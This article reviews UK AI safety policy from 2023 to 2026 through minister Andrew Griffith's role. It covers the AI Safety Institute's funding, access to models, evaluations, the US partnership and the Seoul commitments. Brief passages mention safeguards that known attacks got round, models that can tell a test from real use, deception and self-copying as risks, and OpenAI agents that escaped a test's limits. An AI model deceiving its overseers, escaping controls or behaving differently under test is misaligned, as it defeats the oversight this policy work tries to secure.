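# Andrew Griffith on the AI Safety Institute and the follow-up to the Bletchley summit

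## Griffith's post and his view of AI rules after Bletchley

Andrew Griffith is a British Conservative politician who was Minister for Science, Research and Innovation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from 13 November 2023 to 5 July 2024, the last months of Rishi Sunak's government. Less than two weeks before his appointment, the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. DSIT spent the following months carrying out what the summit had agreed. That work included building the AI Safety Institute (the Institute), a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Griffith was never the minister for AI, so his remarks on the subject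 need to be distinguished from those of his colleagues.

Griffith came to the job from finance. He has a law degree from Nottingham and is a chartered accountant, according to Research Professional News, and London Tech Week's *Andrew Griffith, MP* lists a seat on the board of the broadcaster Sky from 2008 to 2019. He entered Parliament in 2019. According to his official biography, the UK government's *Andrew Griffith MP*, he ran the Downing Street policy unit for a time in 2022 and then spent a year as Economic Secretary to the Treasury, a post informally known as City minister. When he replaced George Freeman as science minister, he wrote that he hoped to "unleash capital" for new technology (Times Higher Education, *Andrew Griffith named new UK science minister*, 2023), which was broadly in line with what he later said about AI.

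### Which minister spoke for AI

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, headed the department and presented its main AI policies. Viscount Camrose was Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, but he sat in the House of Lords and could not answer for AI in the Commons, so Saqib Bhatti, Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy, covered it there. The UK government's *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy)* lists among his duties supporting the AI programme in the Commons, "including the AI Safety Institute". APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024) records that Bhatti met parliamentarians on 26 February 2024 to discuss the government's AI regulation plans.

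The UK government's *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Research and Innovation)* lists Griffith's duties, which include space, life sciences, quantum technology and research funding, but not AI. The closest is "regulation of innovation", which covers how rules treat new technologies in general. His responsibility for AI is easy to overstate for two reasons. As a Minister of State, he outranked Camrose and Bhatti, who were parliamentary under-secretaries. Also, an earlier version of the science post, which Amanda Solloway and then George Freeman held between 2020 and 2022, did include AI, according to the UK government's *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Science, Research and Innovation)*.

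Griffith's parliamentary record is also easy to misread because ministers sometimes repeat statements made by colleagues in the other House. On 8 May 2024 Griffith issued a written statement about the Intellectual Property Office, the agency that grants patents and trade marks. The statement, UK Parliament's *Ministerial priorities for the Intellectual Property Office for 2024 to 2025* (2024), opens with Griffith explaining that he is repeating a statement Camrose made the same day in the Lords. Everything after that line is Camrose's, including a first-person passage about "my priorities" for the agency. Intellectual property was Camrose's brief. The statement also mentions "the UK's strengths in AI", so anyone searching Griffith's record for AI will find Camrose's words under Griffith's name. In UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), it is Camrose who repeats a colleague's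 statement, telling the Lords what Paul Scully, Bhatti's predecessor, had said.

A written answer is a minister's published reply to a written question from a member of Parliament. Officials normally draft it, and the minister issues it in his or her own name. It is therefore good evidence of government policy on a given date and of which minister took responsibility for the wording. It is poor evidence of private opinion, because a minister with doubts would normally sign the agreed line anyway. We can learn about the minister from it mainly when it departs from that line. Camrose's reply of 1 May 2024 to a question about AI legislation is typical in that it restates a policy paper from three months earlier. The reply appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the parliamentary record.

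### What Bletchley left to be done

Scully's original statement to the Commons, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), set out the summit's results. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recorded an initial shared understanding of frontier AI and its risks and promised to cooperate further on the evidence. The government launched the Institute and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair a "State of the Science" report on what frontier models can do and the dangers they pose. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed a plan for testing models before and after release.

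The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement summarising a session on 2 November, sets out the terms of the testing plan. Ten countries and the European Union took part in the session. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the UK. China, which had joined the Declaration, was not among them. The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

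The governments recognised that they have an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations are carried out on frontier models "developed within their countries". An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Under the statement, these tests should look for harmful capabilities, especially those bearing on national security and public safety, and should happen both before and after deployment. The governments' commitments are softly worded. They "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing capacity, and they "will plan to collaborate" and to share results where they can do so safely and appropriately. Developers remain responsible for designing and running their own safety tests. The statement contains no duty on companies to hand over models, no minimum period of access, no penalty for refusing and no power to stop a release.

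Ministers described it in firmer language. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records Donelan telling the Commons on 9 November that the summit had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", which she called a game changer. The chair's statement was not the only basis for this, since in Scully's account the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models and to work with the Institute before release. But these commitments were voluntary, and no law enforces them. Matt Rodda, replying for Labour, asked how ministers would compel a new company to join, and what would happen if an existing one stopped cooperating. Donelan named no mechanism for either case. Camrose came closer to an answer on 28 November, when the Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee asked what sanction a company would face for declining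 the government's safety suggestions. In the committee's *Large language models* (2023), he said that if the company had broken no existing rule, its refusal would itself be evidence of a need to regulate quickly.

### Griffith's argument from investment

Griffith gave his view of AI rules in an interview at the government's Global Investment Summit at Hampton Court in late November 2023, about two weeks into the job. City A.M.'s *Firmer AI rules could deliver investment boost, says science minister* quotes him as wanting a "balanced regulatory environment" because "you need some regulation, some guardrails to make artificial intelligence investable at scale". He added that the amount of capital was "rarely the limiting factor" and that new technologies needed more "regulatory certainty".

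He did not spell out the mechanism, but a made-up example shows how it could work. Suppose a company needs £50 million now, and will be worth £100 million if future rules are light and £20 million if they are heavy, with even odds. Investing today brings an expected profit of £10 million. An investor who waits until Parliament settles the matter, and invests only if the rules are light, can expect £25 million, ignoring any losses from the delay. The investor therefore does better to wait, even though the money is available and the company is a decent investment today, and settling the rules early removes that reason to wait.

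The example also shows that certainty alone is not enough, because this investor would stay out altogether if the rules were certain to be heavy. That is presumably why Griffith asked for "balanced" rules and only "some" of them. Certainty also does not require a statute, since a believable promise of no new rules for ten years would work just as well. The argument is about predictability, not whether a model is dangerous, and would apply equally to drones, which City A.M. reports Griffith discussing alongside AI. He gave no figures, at least in the quoted remarks, for how much AI investment was being held back by uncertainty.

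### The government's case for waiting

City A.M. compared these remarks with Camrose's. Earlier in November, Camrose had told a Financial Times conference that there would be no new AI law in the "short term", citing a "risk of premature regulation". He argued that rushing to regulate could slow the industry without making anyone safer, according to UKTN's *UK will not regulate AI in the ‘short term’* (2023).

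Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a Lords exchange of 24 October in which Camrose said that nobody yet understood AI's risks or potential well enough to write rules that would not be premature. He told the Lords committee a month later that the government had "no philosophical objection" to legislation but lacked evidence about frontier AI, and that he expected binding requirements to come at some point. Donelan argued more from timing, telling the Commons that a bill would take about a year and that the next set of models was due within six months. Ministers also denied that they were leaving a gap in regulation. Asked on 4 December for a timescale for legislation, Camrose replied that existing regulators already had powers over AI within their own fields and were using them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

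The fullest version came on 6 February 2024, in the government's response to the consultation on its AI regulation White Paper, the policy paper of March 2023 that had asked existing regulators to apply five general principles to AI. The response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), called voluntary measures "right today" and accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate. It then listed what the government would need to establish first:

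- existing measures were no longer adequate, and a targeted remedy was available;
- ministers lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk;
- a mandatory rule would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

Any such law would apply to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems. The department suggested identifying them by both the computing power used in training and tests of capability. It gave no date for legislation.

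This is a more careful position than "no regulation", but the same paper also contains reasons not to delay. The department conceded that its sector-by-sector approach could miss significant risks from general-purpose models, that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to govern as more firms built such systems. The second condition is also awkward in practice, because the clearest proof that a voluntary promise has failed is a company breaking it, possibly with a model already in public use. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, had warned in the November debate that if Britain waited, other jurisdictions would legislate first and set the rules.

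### Did Griffith and Camrose disagree?

Griffith was probably no firmer than Camrose on the question of a bill. City A.M. drew the contrast between them, and "firmer" is its headline's word. In the words it quotes, Griffith neither proposes legislation nor criticises Camrose. The department's use of "guardrails" did not imply a statute either. Donelan had called for "the right guardrails" on 9 November, in the same speech in which she warned against rushing into inadequate legislation.

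The setting supports the same reading. City A.M. paraphrases Griffith as saying that the government was looking to draw up rules for AI, clean aviation and drones so that firms could innovate. On the same day DSIT confirmed three "regulatory sandboxes", schemes in which companies try out a product under supervision before launch, for drones, aviation and self-piloting vessels. Rules of this kind set out how a firm can get a product to market. They fall within Griffith's brief for the regulation of innovation, and regulators can often produce them without a new Act. Camrose had ruled out new AI law for the time being, but a minister could hold that position and still support such rules, as Camrose more or less did. He told the Lords committee that safety was "a necessary precondition to innovation", because people will not adopt technology they do not trust. His argument linked rules to growth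 through users rather than through investors, as Griffith's had.

Camrose and Griffith still differed in emphasis, which matters more than the supposed quarrel over a bill. Camrose worried that early rules would drive business away, while Griffith's premise was that unsettled rules keep money out. By February the government had announced that it would eventually impose binding requirements, but it had not yet identified the companies or chosen the terms. This was very nearly the kind of uncertainty that Griffith thought kept investors waiting. The department seems to have noticed the problem, since its list of open questions included how to provide "regulatory certainty" while keeping the system adaptable. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024) reported that start-ups seemed fairly relaxed about the prospect of binding rules, which suggests the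 chilling effect may have been modest.

The next Labour government supported binding rules for the most powerful AI companies, a conclusion Griffith had not drawn. In a written answer of 31 July 2024, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ministers defended the rules partly on the ground that they would end "current regulatory uncertainty". Griffith's premise can support that policy, but nothing he told City A.M. shows that he wanted it to.

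### The 2024 "scientific superpower" keynote

Griffith set out his outlook at greater length in a 2024 keynote to an audience from the Oxford–Cambridge research cluster, though he never mentioned AI. In *Making the UK a Scientific Superpower*, he credits British success to strong research and a large pool of capital, and wants government to remove "blockages and frictions", buy more new technology and tolerate more failure. His examples of friction are mostly about planning permission and laboratory space.

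Griffith mentioned AI once, in the questions afterwards, when asked whether Brexit had helped British science. He said that it let the country set its own rules, and gave several examples, including gene editing, animal welfare and "how you think about artificial intelligence". He did not say what British AI rules should contain. He advised against diverging from the EU for its own sake, but thought a mid-sized market could compete by being more agile than its rivals in regulation.

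The example Griffith developed in the keynote was insurance. He said that by changing the rules inherited from the EU on long-term insurance contracts, the government had won a commitment from insurers to invest an extra £100 billion by 2031. This illustrates the City A.M. argument that a well-chosen rule releases capital. But loosening an old financial rule is very different from deciding whether a government should examine an AI model before its release, and the keynote does not address that question or the Institute.

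## What the Institute had in money, staff and access to models

According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), Griffith answered questions for his department at five Commons sessions between 15 November 2023 and 22 May 2024 and did not discuss the Institute at any of them. He has no known written answers about it either. Donelan, Camrose and Bhatti spoke for the Institute, which is consistent with the division of duties. Griffith answered several questions about other parts of AI policy, mostly on research funding and skills.

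| Date | Questioner | Question | Griffith's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Elliot Colburn, Conservative | How young people in his constituency would get the skills that AI demands | Millions of pounds for scholarships, PhD placements and fellowships in fields such as AI and quantum technology |
| By 12 December 2023 (written) | Matt Hancock, independent | Planned government spending on five "critical technologies" in 2024–25 | Over £2.5 billion spent on AI since 2014 |
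| 26 April 2024 (written) | An MP | Progress on nine new AI research hubs | £86 million invested |
| 22 May 2024 | Theresa Villiers, Conservative | Whether research money would help raise output in the health service | £15.5 million for AI that locates cancer cells for radiotherapy |

The largest of these figures, the £2.5 billion spent on AI over the past decade, is also the least informative. Hancock had asked about the coming financial year. According to PublicTechnology's *Government has spent £2.5bn on AI in past decade* (2023), Griffith gave sums that the government had announced for future years for the other four technologies, such as £2.5 billion over ten years for quantum, but gave only past spending for AI. That spending averages roughly £250 million a year across government, and his answer doesn't indicate how much went on safety.

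The £86 million for research hubs came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of university research. Griffith described the hubs, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, as groups of universities and businesses that would apply AI to problems from healthcare to power-efficient electronics. The hubs had no role in testing frontier models.

Griffith's closest link to the Institute was through research funding, which was part of his brief. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the Institute's money would come from public research and development spending, which was due to reach £20 billion the following year. Griffith quoted the same figure to the Commons on 10 January 2024. None of his answers shows that he had a say in the Institute's share.

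### Committed money and promised money

The only firm sum in the founding paper is the £100 million that the government had given to the Institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers announced the Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the Institute that November. The Taskforce's safety research moved to the Institute, while its other two jobs, finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities, stayed with the department. The paper does not divide the £100 million between the three jobs, so the Institute may have had rather less than that to spend.

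The government promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the Institute could show that it still needed that much. The paper does not give the 2024–25 amount. The total can't be calculated by multiplying £100 million by the number of years left, because that sum was an initial investment, not an annual budget.

Donelan told the Commons science committee on 13 December 2023 that the government was "investing more than any other nation in AI safety", according to UK Parliament. The founding paper bases the same claim on the £100 million but doesn't give any other country's spending.

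In May 2024, Donelan announced £8.5 million in new grants for outside researchers, which the Institute was to run with two public research funders. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the first phase had £4 million for around 20 projects, or about £200,000 each, with the rest to follow in later phases. The Institute also had priority access to the AI Research Resource, a publicly funded pool of computing power that was to include the Isambard-AI cluster in Bristol. This access mattered because running large numbers of tests on an advanced model takes specialised hardware.

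Griffith later had to defend a spending promise for a different project. In September 2024, by then in opposition, he attacked Labour for dropping a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh that he said would have advanced AI research. Peter Kyle, the new Secretary of State, asked whether the Conservatives had fully funded it. Griffith said they had, arguing that the £1.3 billion would have come through UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, which receives nearly £9 billion a year. He added that governments also make "forward-looking commitments and declarations of intent". Kyle objected that the last Chancellor had announced the machine without allocating any money to it. Parallel Parliament's *Hospitality Sector* (2025), a collection of Griffith's speeches named after the most recent one, includes the exchange. The Institute's funding after 2024–25 was also a declaration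 of intent, and a new government could have dropped it just as easily, but Labour kept the Institute.

### Researchers and officials

Before the Frontier AI Taskforce became the Institute, the department told Parliament that the Taskforce had 14 researchers and meant to hire more, according to Parallel Parliament. Those researchers became the core of the Institute, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair.

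Asked how many civil servants were working on the government's register of AI risks, Bhatti said on 19 February 2024 that ten were, within a "wider AI Policy Directorate and AI Safety Institute of roughly 200 officials" (Parallel Parliament). The 200 included teams working on regulation, strategy, British AI capability and international engagement. The total therefore combines officials who draft regulation policy with researchers who design tests of, for example, a model's hacking ability, and only the researchers add to the country's capacity to examine models. Bhatti gave no separate number for the Institute or its technical staff, so his answer doesn't show how fast the original 14 had grown.

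The department also planned to borrow staff from AI companies. This would have brought in people who knew how the newest systems worked, but some might have examined their own employer's products, or a competitor's. Independence from industry was meant to be one of the Institute's strengths. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes its researchers as working "away from the conflicts of interest they'd face in the industry". The founding paper does not explain how the Institute would handle such conflicts among seconded staff.

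### How access to an unreleased model works

Pre-deployment testing required the developer's consent, because the Institute had no legal right to see a model. Leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce "priority access" to their systems. The founding paper says only that the government "will seek" the same access for the Institute, so that its staff could carry out "unhindered" evaluations.

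If a company agrees, the two sides have to settle what kind of access the testers get. The most basic kind is an account for sending the model prompts and reading its replies. This shows how the product behaves, but not always what the model is able to do. If a tester asks for help making a nerve agent and the model refuses, the model may lack the information, or safeguards may be blocking the reply. To find out which, testers would normally want a version with the safeguards switched off, or permission to train the model further themselves. The founding paper set out plans for both attacks on complete systems and closer examination of individual safeguards. An ordinary user account is enough for many of the attacks, but probably not for much of the closer examination.

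The Institute then runs its tests, with help from defence and security specialists where national security is at stake. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a Lords committee, Donelan (2023) said that only governments could do this part because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge and running them "could have legal ramifications for private actors". Afterwards the Institute shares its findings as it thinks appropriate, and the company decides whether to release the model.

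A developer could hold back at any of these stages. It could refuse access or offer only a user account. It could send the model a few days before launch, leaving little time to test it and even less to fix anything. It could also keep training the model after the tests, so that the results would apply to a slightly different system from the one the public receives. None of this would break a law. The founding paper listed the risk that evaluators underestimate a model as a problem for the Institute to research, and limited access makes that error more likely.

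The Institute's conclusions had no formal force either. The founding paper says that it "is not a regulator", that it would not declare any system safe, and that it would take no responsibility for release decisions. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company has less to fear from letting testers in if they cannot block its product, and the Institute avoids vouching for a model that later does harm. The paper also says that evaluations may fail to find the limits of what a model can do, which is a good reason not to certify models as safe. But if the Institute found something alarming and warned the company and ministers, the company could still release the model. The department said it was "developing processes" for companies to act on such warnings, but did not describe them.

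Parliament would not necessarily hear about a warning. Camrose told the Lords on 9 May 2024 that the Institute reported directly to the Secretary of State and would publish findings "where it is appropriate to do so", after considering proprietary, sensitive and national security information (Parallel Parliament). Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed account of how a model helped a tester design a weapon would be dangerous. But Camrose's wording also let the Institute withhold commercial secrets, and it did not commit the Institute even to naming the companies that had cooperated.

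### The first evaluations

The founding paper set four priorities for early tests. The first was misuse, such as a model giving real help to someone planning a cyberattack or trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. The second was harm to society, including manipulation, biased outputs and discrimination. The third was how well a model's safeguards and security withstand a determined attacker. The fourth was whether a model has abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its human operators or copying itself without help.

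By the week of the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Institute had published what the department called "headline results from a recent evaluation exercise" (Parallel Parliament), so it was testing advanced models within about six months of its launch. The results do not establish whether developers had given it access to their models, because testers can examine any model already on sale without the developer's help.

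The Institute also released the code for Inspect, its software platform for running evaluations, free for anyone to use. When an MP asked about using Inspect in AI projects for healthcare and transport, the department replied that the platform was meant to make safety evaluations more standardised and easier to reproduce, and would not directly support the development of new products (Parallel Parliament). Two teams that word their questions or score the answers differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A shared platform lets one team rerun the other's test exactly. Outside researchers could use Inspect only on models they could already access.

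### The dispute over access

According to StreetGuide's *Topical Questions* (2024), Labour's spokesman, Matt Rodda, told the Commons on 22 May 2024 that developers of frontier AI had "refused to share information with the Safety Institute, leaving it toothless", and he called for binding regulation. Griffith was on the front bench and had opened that part of the session because Donelan was in South Korea, but Bhatti answered Rodda.

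Bhatti replied that he did "not agree with that categorisation". He praised the Bletchley summit, said that regulators would do their job and that the government would legislate "at some point", and complained that Labour could not say what its own law would contain. He did not name a developer that had given the Institute access to an unreleased model, or say how many such models it had tested. An example would have been an effective answer to Rodda, but confidentiality may have prevented Bhatti from giving one, so his silence is only weak evidence that Rodda was right.

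Six days later the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published a report that was harder to dismiss as party politics, because its chair, Greg Clark, was a Conservative. The MPs praised the Institute's "impressive and growing" team and its influence on international discussion of AI safety, but expressed "major concern" that it could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. This complaint was narrower than Rodda's, which was about information in general, but more damaging to the government's case. Donelan had presented testing before release as a main achievement of Bletchley, and a body that can examine a model only once the public has it can do little to prevent harm from the release.

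The committee wanted the next government to keep "empowering" the Institute to recruit the staff it needed. More staff would not have solved the problem of access to models, because the Institute needed either more cooperation from companies or a legal power to require access.

### A promise of legal powers

Labour won the election in July 2024 and at first proposed to create such a power. On 14 October Feryal Clark, a minister in the department, said the government would bring in binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful systems. She added, "We also intend to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing" (Parallel Parliament). Three days later she said a consultation would follow "shortly" (Parallel Parliament).

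A statutory footing means that an Act of Parliament establishes a body, so ministers cannot abolish it without returning to Parliament. An Act could make the Institute permanent but still leave it dependent on companies' goodwill for access to models, so the promised rules for developers mattered at least as much. By 15 January 2025 the department was saying instead that its proposals would put the Institute on a "permanent footing" (UK Parliament (2025)). Ministers can call a body permanent without passing a law, but it is hard to tell whether the change in wording was deliberate.

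Kyle announced the change of name to AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 (Kyle, 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*). In a statement to Parliament ten days later (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*), he said the new name better reflected priorities on which the team had "always focussed", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

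The claim of continuity is only partly right. The founding paper covered weapons and cyberattacks, but it also included biased outputs and systemic discrimination under the second of its four priorities. Kyle assigned bias and discrimination to other parts of his department and gave the Institute a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office. He kept the concern about loss of control, warning that some risks might come "from the models themselves". He also promised tests of models from any country, "open or closed". The Institute can examine open models without permission after release, because anyone can download them, but it still needs permission to see a closed model before release.

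In July 2025 ministers gave two answers that suggest different approaches to regulating AI. On the 8th Clark answered a question about mandatory pre-deployment testing by saying that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" (Parallel Parliament). Two days later an MP asked whether the Institute would get statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied on the 18th, in *AI Security Institute*, that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" and that existing regulators were best placed to do it.

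Regulating at the point of use means the health regulator deals with AI in hospitals and the financial regulator with AI in banks. This makes sense for ordinary products, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. It is less convincing for the dangers the Institute studies, because a criminal who uses a model to plan a cyberattack has no sector regulator, and by then the developer has already released the model. The word "most" leaves room for an exception for frontier AI, which Labour's manifesto had promised.

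### Voluntary testing since 2025

Testing has meanwhile grown. On 28 October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, by then the responsible junior minister, said that the Institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, both before and after release, "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (Parallel Parliament). That is an average of more than one a month, and the tests before release indicate that the Institute gained at least some of the early access that the committee had found missing. But the total does not separate tests before and after release, and it leaves out any models that developers chose not to submit.

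Narayan was answering a question about making such tests compulsory, which members of both Houses have kept raising. In a Lords exchange in January 2026, a peer quoted the Institute's warning about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced systems. The minister said the government took the Institute's research "very seriously", then repeated the argument about regulating AI at the point of use (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). Narayan's written answer of 28 April 2026 began the same way, although the question was about requiring independent assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, when there is not yet any use to regulate (Parallel Parliament).

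On 20 May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that the government was building expertise through the Institute, developing a private industry to check AI systems, and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use". The next questioner asked whether relying on voluntary commitments through the Institute was enough, given leading scientists' warnings about existential risk (Westminster Brief).

That July several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits the company had set for a test. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan to ask for an update on this and other matters, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Rules that apply at the point of use would have been of little help, because the agents escaped during a test and not while a customer was using them.

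## The US agreement, the Seoul summit and the interim scientific report

American companies build most frontier models, so the Institute needed good relations with Washington as well as with developers. In April and May 2024 the government signed a testing agreement with the United States, published the interim version of the scientific report it had commissioned at Bletchley, and co-hosted a second summit in Seoul. Griffith spoke in Parliament about only one of these, the summit, and gave it two sentences. He has no known written answer on any of the three. His colleagues answered MPs' written questions about AI diplomacy. Donelan answered one in February about safety talks with other countries, and Bhatti answered one in April about which ministers would go to Seoul (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

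### The agreement with the United States

Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April. Such memorandums state what governments intend to do together and are usually not legally binding. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo said she had committed at Bletchley to a formal partnership between the two countries' institutes. On 16 April, Donelan told the Commons about the signing in a statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), which Camrose repeated in the Lords. Griffith took questions in the Commons the next day. His answers, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, were about recyclable circuit boards, maths education and research into respiratory disease.

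According to the UK government's summary of the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, computing infrastructure and procedures. Running the same software, such as Inspect, would not be enough, because testers also have to agree on matters such as how many attempts a model gets. Otherwise, honest tests of the same model could give the two governments conflicting results. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on one attempt in ten. A tester who allows a single attempt will usually record a failure, while one who allows ten and counts any success as a pass will record a pass about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

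The institutes also planned "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This is the only promise in the summary that includes a number, and it was easy to keep because it did not involve the harder task of getting access to a model before its release.

The institutes were to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The mention of contracts could matter a good deal, because if a developer shows the Institute an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, the Institute may need the company's consent before passing the results to its American partner. The company would then have some control over what the two governments tell each other. The institutes committed only to "explore" staff exchanges. They also planned to do joint technical research and to work with other governments on international standards for safety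 testing.

Donelan said in her statement that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches and would be well placed to evaluate the next generation of models. She was mostly right. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results that November and December. They tested the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also attacked Claude's safeguards, and found that known techniques could usually get round the built-in ones. The memorandum had provided for a joint test only of a public model. These tests went further, but still depended on the companies' consent.

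In June 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test models for national security dangers, but Lutnick also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That task is in tension with the 2024 plan for Britain and the United States to develop testing standards together, since any British rules for frontier developers would apply mainly to American companies.

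### The interim scientific report

The government published the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI on 17 May, four days before the Seoul summit opened. Yoshua Bengio chaired it and 75 experts contributed, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The Institute provided the secretariat, but Bhatti told the Commons on 23 May that the report was "fully independent" (Streetguide, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

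Griffith has no known comment on the report, so the statements of its purpose come from colleagues or the department. According to the UK government's press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the immediate purpose was to inform the discussions in Seoul. Bhatti said a longer-term purpose was to give policymakers everywhere a single source of information to base their decisions on. Buckley (2024), in *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, a summary for the trade body techUK, adds that it was meant to assess technical methods for reducing the risks.

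The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and leaves out narrower tools such as software that only reads medical scans. It summarises research and does not recommend policies. It groups the risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society.

Bhatti began his overview for the Commons with the benefits, including scientific breakthroughs and greater prosperity. He then mentioned disinformation campaigns, fraud and scams as examples of misuse, and said that future advances could disrupt the labour market and concentrate economic power. He left out the possibility that people could lose control of an advanced system, which the report discusses at some length. He did say that every existing method of assessing the risks has limitations, an uncomfortable finding for a government investing heavily in evaluations.

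The experts disagreed about how capable current systems were and how quickly they would improve. Much of the dispute was over whether developers could keep making rapid progress by using more data and computing power, or would run into fundamental limits. They also disagreed about how likely loss of control was, but broadly agreed that the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause it.

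How long governments have to prepare depends on which view of progress is right. If larger models are enough, dangerous abilities could arrive within a few years, and governments would need safeguards ready before the evidence was complete. If progress depends on a new discovery, they probably have longer. Ministers could therefore cite the report to support Camrose's argument that it was too early to legislate, while their critics could use the same uncertainty to argue for precaution. Bengio gave his own view outside the report. Chris Bryant, replying to Bhatti for Labour, said Bengio thought it obvious that more regulatory measures would be needed.

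Bhatti called producing the report in six months an extraordinary achievement, and pointed out that the UN's climate panel takes five to seven years for each assessment. The speed was necessary because even a two-year-old survey of AI would describe systems that few people still used.

The department had expected the final version by the end of 2024. Kyle (2025) sent it to the chair of the Commons science committee on 29 January 2025. Its assessment was more serious in some areas, most clearly biology. The interim report had found no clear current biological threat from general-purpose systems, but the final version noted that a leading developer had since raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. By the second edition, in February 2026, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a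 novice develop a biological weapon. That edition also warned that models could increasingly tell a test from real use, which makes evaluations harder to trust.

### What the government wanted from Seoul

The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), published in April, announced two days of talks. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, would chair an online session for leaders on 21 May, and technology ministers would meet in Seoul the next day. The hosts wanted to discuss what the most advanced models might be able to do. They also wanted further safety commitments from developers. Company leaders would report on how they were keeping the promises they made at Bletchley. The agenda also gave more room to innovation and the fair sharing of AI's benefits than the Bletchley agenda had.

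Griffith mentioned the summit on its second day, in the same Commons session in which Rodda and Bhatti argued over access to models. Chris Elmore, a Labour MP, had asked for a statement on the department's responsibilities, a stock question that lets a minister open the last part of the session with remarks on any topic they choose. Griffith said that Donelan was in South Korea, building on the government's progress and on British leadership at Bletchley "to tackle the risks of artificial intelligence". He then listed AI with quantum technology, life sciences and telecommunications as fields that were making Britain a "science and tech superpower", and ended by attacking Labour. Elmore's follow-up was about the next head of UK Research and Innovation, so Griffith did not need to say more about Seoul.

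This is one of Griffith's few references to the dangers of AI rather than its uses or funding. He did not say which risks he meant or how the summit would reduce them. He was also standing in for Donelan, so the statement, like a written answer, is little evidence of his own view.

### What the summit produced

Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, including Zhipu AI from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. Each company that had not already published a safety framework agreed to do so before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. In its framework, a company would identify the severe risks that a model might pose, set a threshold at which each risk would be "deemed intolerable", and explain how it planned to keep its models below those thresholds. If it could not do so, it promised to "not develop or deploy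 a model or system at all".

That last promise went further than anything the companies had agreed at Bletchley, where the testing plan did not commit them to holding a model back. But under the Seoul commitments a company sets its own thresholds, decides how to test against them and judges whether it has passed. It takes advice from others, including its home government, only "as appropriate". Bryant asked whether developers were "still marking their own homework". Bhatti accepted that the agreements were voluntary.

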